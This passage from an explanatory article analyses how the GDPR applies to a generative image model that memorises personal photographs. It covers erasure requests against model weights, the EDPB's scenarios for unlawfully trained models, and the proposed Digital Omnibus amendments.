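Article 9 also covers data that reveals someone's health, religion or ethnic origin, whether or not anyone uses it for identification. If a model memorises a portrait from a skin clinic's files, the portrait reveals that the person pictured was a patient. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Sensitive and ordinary data are harder to separate in a model's weights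 than in a table. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interest, so the clinic would need another basis, such as its patients' explicit consent.

### What the woman can ask for

The woman can ask whether the company processes her data and request a copy. If the company relies on legitimate interest to process it, she can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. She can also demand erasure, for instance if her objection succeeds or if the company processed her data unlawfully. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous.

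The company first has to find her. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require an organisation to keep identifying information solely to answer such requests, but she can supply it herself. If she sends the portrait from the staff page, the company can search its folder for near-identical files without using face recognition, then prompt the model with their captions. If she sends a different photograph, the company may have to compare her face with a million others. She can consent to that comparison for herself, but not for the people in the other photographs.

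If the tests find nothing about her in the weights, the company can delete her photographs and tell her how it tested the model. If the tests reproduce her portrait, the company also has to deal with the data about her in the weights.

### Is erasure from weights workable?

A developer could call this unworkable. No part of the file belongs to the woman alone, techniques for making a model forget someone are unreliable, and retraining costs about as much as the original training. If only one person in a thousand asked for erasure each year, the company would receive 1,000 requests, or nearly three a day. Requiring a new model for each request would in practice forbid large generators, including those that had memorised only one face.

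The usual reply is that difficulty is no exemption, and the GDPR's wording supports this. The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression and some research, among others, but none for disproportionate effort. The regulation does include that exception elsewhere, for example when an organisation would have to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else. If difficulty were an excuse, a company could also escape its duties by storing data in the form that was hardest to search.

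This reply is right about whether the law applies, but it does not settle what a regulator should order. The EDPB lets regulators consider technical and financial feasibility when they choose a measure, along with the gravity of the breach, the risks to people and the amount of data involved. The company could, for example, block the woman's portrait immediately and retrain the model every three months without the photographs of everyone who had asked by then. Each of the four training runs a year would cover about 250 people. Because training takes time, some of them would wait longer than the GDPR's three-month maximum, and the regulator would have to tolerate that delay.

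Erasure is much easier before training, when it means deleting a few files. The EDPB suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. It also suggests an unconditional opt-out, and a way for people to report memorised data and explain how to reproduce it. These extra safeguards can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interest. They work only for people who know that the company has their pictures, and few people whose pictures were collected from the web know this.

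Publishing the weights makes erasure harder. The company would have to tell known recipients about the erasure, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort, and take reasonable steps to inform others. It can post a notice and a corrected model, but it cannot make anonymous downloaders delete the old one.

### Models trained unlawfully

The company may also have had no legal basis for training the model. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether this makes later use of the model unlawful, and the EDPB answered with three scenarios.

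| Scenario | Who uses the model later | Does it still contain personal data? | Effect of the original breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | Yes | Depends on the case; counts against a claim of legitimate interest |
| 2 | Another organisation | Yes | Depends on the case, including whether the new user checked how the developer trained the model |
| 3 | Either | No | Should not affect later use |

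In the first scenario, a regulator's order against the training can also stop the developer from using the model. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed data as possible measures. If that data cannot be erased separately, the regulator may order the developer to delete the whole training set, the model or both, if this is proportionate. It can consider whether retraining could fix the problem. National law may go further, and the EDPB points to an Italian rule that forbids using personal data processed in breach of data protection law.

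The second scenario would apply to an advertising agency that buys the generator. The agency should find out where the photographs came from, whether they had leaked in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court had already found the training unlawful. The check should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the photographs. Providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act must declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

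The third scenario can give developers a financial reason to break the law first and anonymise later. One developer might pay a million people for permission to use their portraits, while another scrapes the same portraits without a legal basis, trains a model on them and then makes the model anonymous. Both can then use or sell their models without any GDPR duties for the weights, so scraping is cheaper for a developer that expects any fine to be less than the price of the permissions. The people in the portraits can complain about the training but have no claim against whoever uses the model.

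The rule also has a benefit, because it rewards a developer for removing memorised faces. If anonymising the model brought no legal advantage, the developer would have less reason to pay for it. The woman may be better off with an unlawfully trained model that retains nothing about her than with a lawful one that returns her portrait.

According to the EDPB, a developer who claims that a model is anonymous must produce evidence. Even if the model is anonymous, regulators can punish the developer for the original training and examine the anonymisation itself. The GDPR still applies to personal data that people supply to the finished model, such as a portrait that a customer uploads for editing.

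It is less clear whether a regulator could order the developer to delete a model that is already anonymous. The EDPB refers to the full list of corrective measures, which includes deleting the model, but then writes that the breach should not affect the model's later operation. Deletion would take away the profit from the breach but would not remove anybody's personal data, so a developer could argue that it is disproportionate. Unless regulators find another way to take away the profit, the incentive to commit such breaches is a weakness in the Opinion.

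### No ruling on a particular model

No European regulator or court is known to have decided whether a particular generative model is anonymous. The Hamburg authority's paper is about language models in general. The Swedish authority considered a particular healthcare project, but the project had not yet trained its model. The Munich judgment on song lyrics was about copyright.

One likely reason is that regulators can often avoid deciding whether a model is anonymous. The training photographs are personal data even if the weights are not, so an authority can find the scraping unlawful without attacking the model. It has to decide when someone demands erasure from the weights or a developer relies on the third scenario. The first developer to rely on that scenario would have the EDPB's guidance but no precedent for how much testing is enough.

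### The Digital Omnibus

Legislators may change these rules before that happens. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data would no longer be personal data for a holder without the means to identify the person. Companies could also rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI models under certain conditions.

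Supporters of a narrower definition of "personal data" want organisations to spend less on data that harms nobody. CIPL, a business-backed think tank, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that reading the term too broadly draws limited compliance resources away from the risks that matter to people. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed narrowing the definition in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the head of the EDPS said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

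The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 and kept the current definition of personal data. They added a separate article on pseudonymisation, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Daten-Omnibus*. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it, but passing it to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls the result a "relative definition", although the definition itself is unchanged. The new article resembles the Court of Justice's ruling in the SRB case. It would make little difference to the face generator, because a sharp portrait can identify the woman without a separate key.

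The Council's article on AI would matter more to the company. It would state that developers and users of AI can process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. This reverses the governments' position in April, when they explicitly opposed such an article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Irish ministers, who led the negotiations, defend the package as a way to cut compliance costs and help European companies compete.

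According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the article would let companies use decades of personal data almost without limit, because the law would assume that their interest prevails. The group adds that the right to object, which the Council presents as a safeguard, already applies, and that the large American companies that hold the most data would benefit most. Cornelißen thinks developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest. This seems the better reading of the text he describes, but companies would cite the article in their favour when they weighed those interests.

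The Council would also allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training data if the developer had not set out to collect it. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would give the company a legal answer to at least part of the erasure problem, since it could leave a hospital portrait in the weights of a query service and block it with a filter. It could hardly publish those weights, because anyone who downloaded them would receive the portrait too. The skin clinic could not use the exception, because it collected its patients' photographs on purpose.

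The package also includes an exception for biometric authentication, such as by face or voice, under the user's sole control. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed it. The exception would cover a person unlocking a device with their own face, but not a company comparing strangers' faces to filter its model's outputs.

Not all governments supported the Council's text. noyb writes that Germany did, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported complaints concern trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is not evidence that it opposes the article on AI training.

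None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Their camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, opposes changing the definition of personal data. The Council also opposes a change, so the current definition will probably survive.

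Under the reported changes, the Council would have the EDPB explain what anonymisation requires in practice. The changes would not settle whether a model's weights are personal data, so the company would still depend on the EDPB's guidelines. But if the article on AI became law, the company would lose less by admitting that its model is not anonymous, because it could more easily find a legal basis for using the model.
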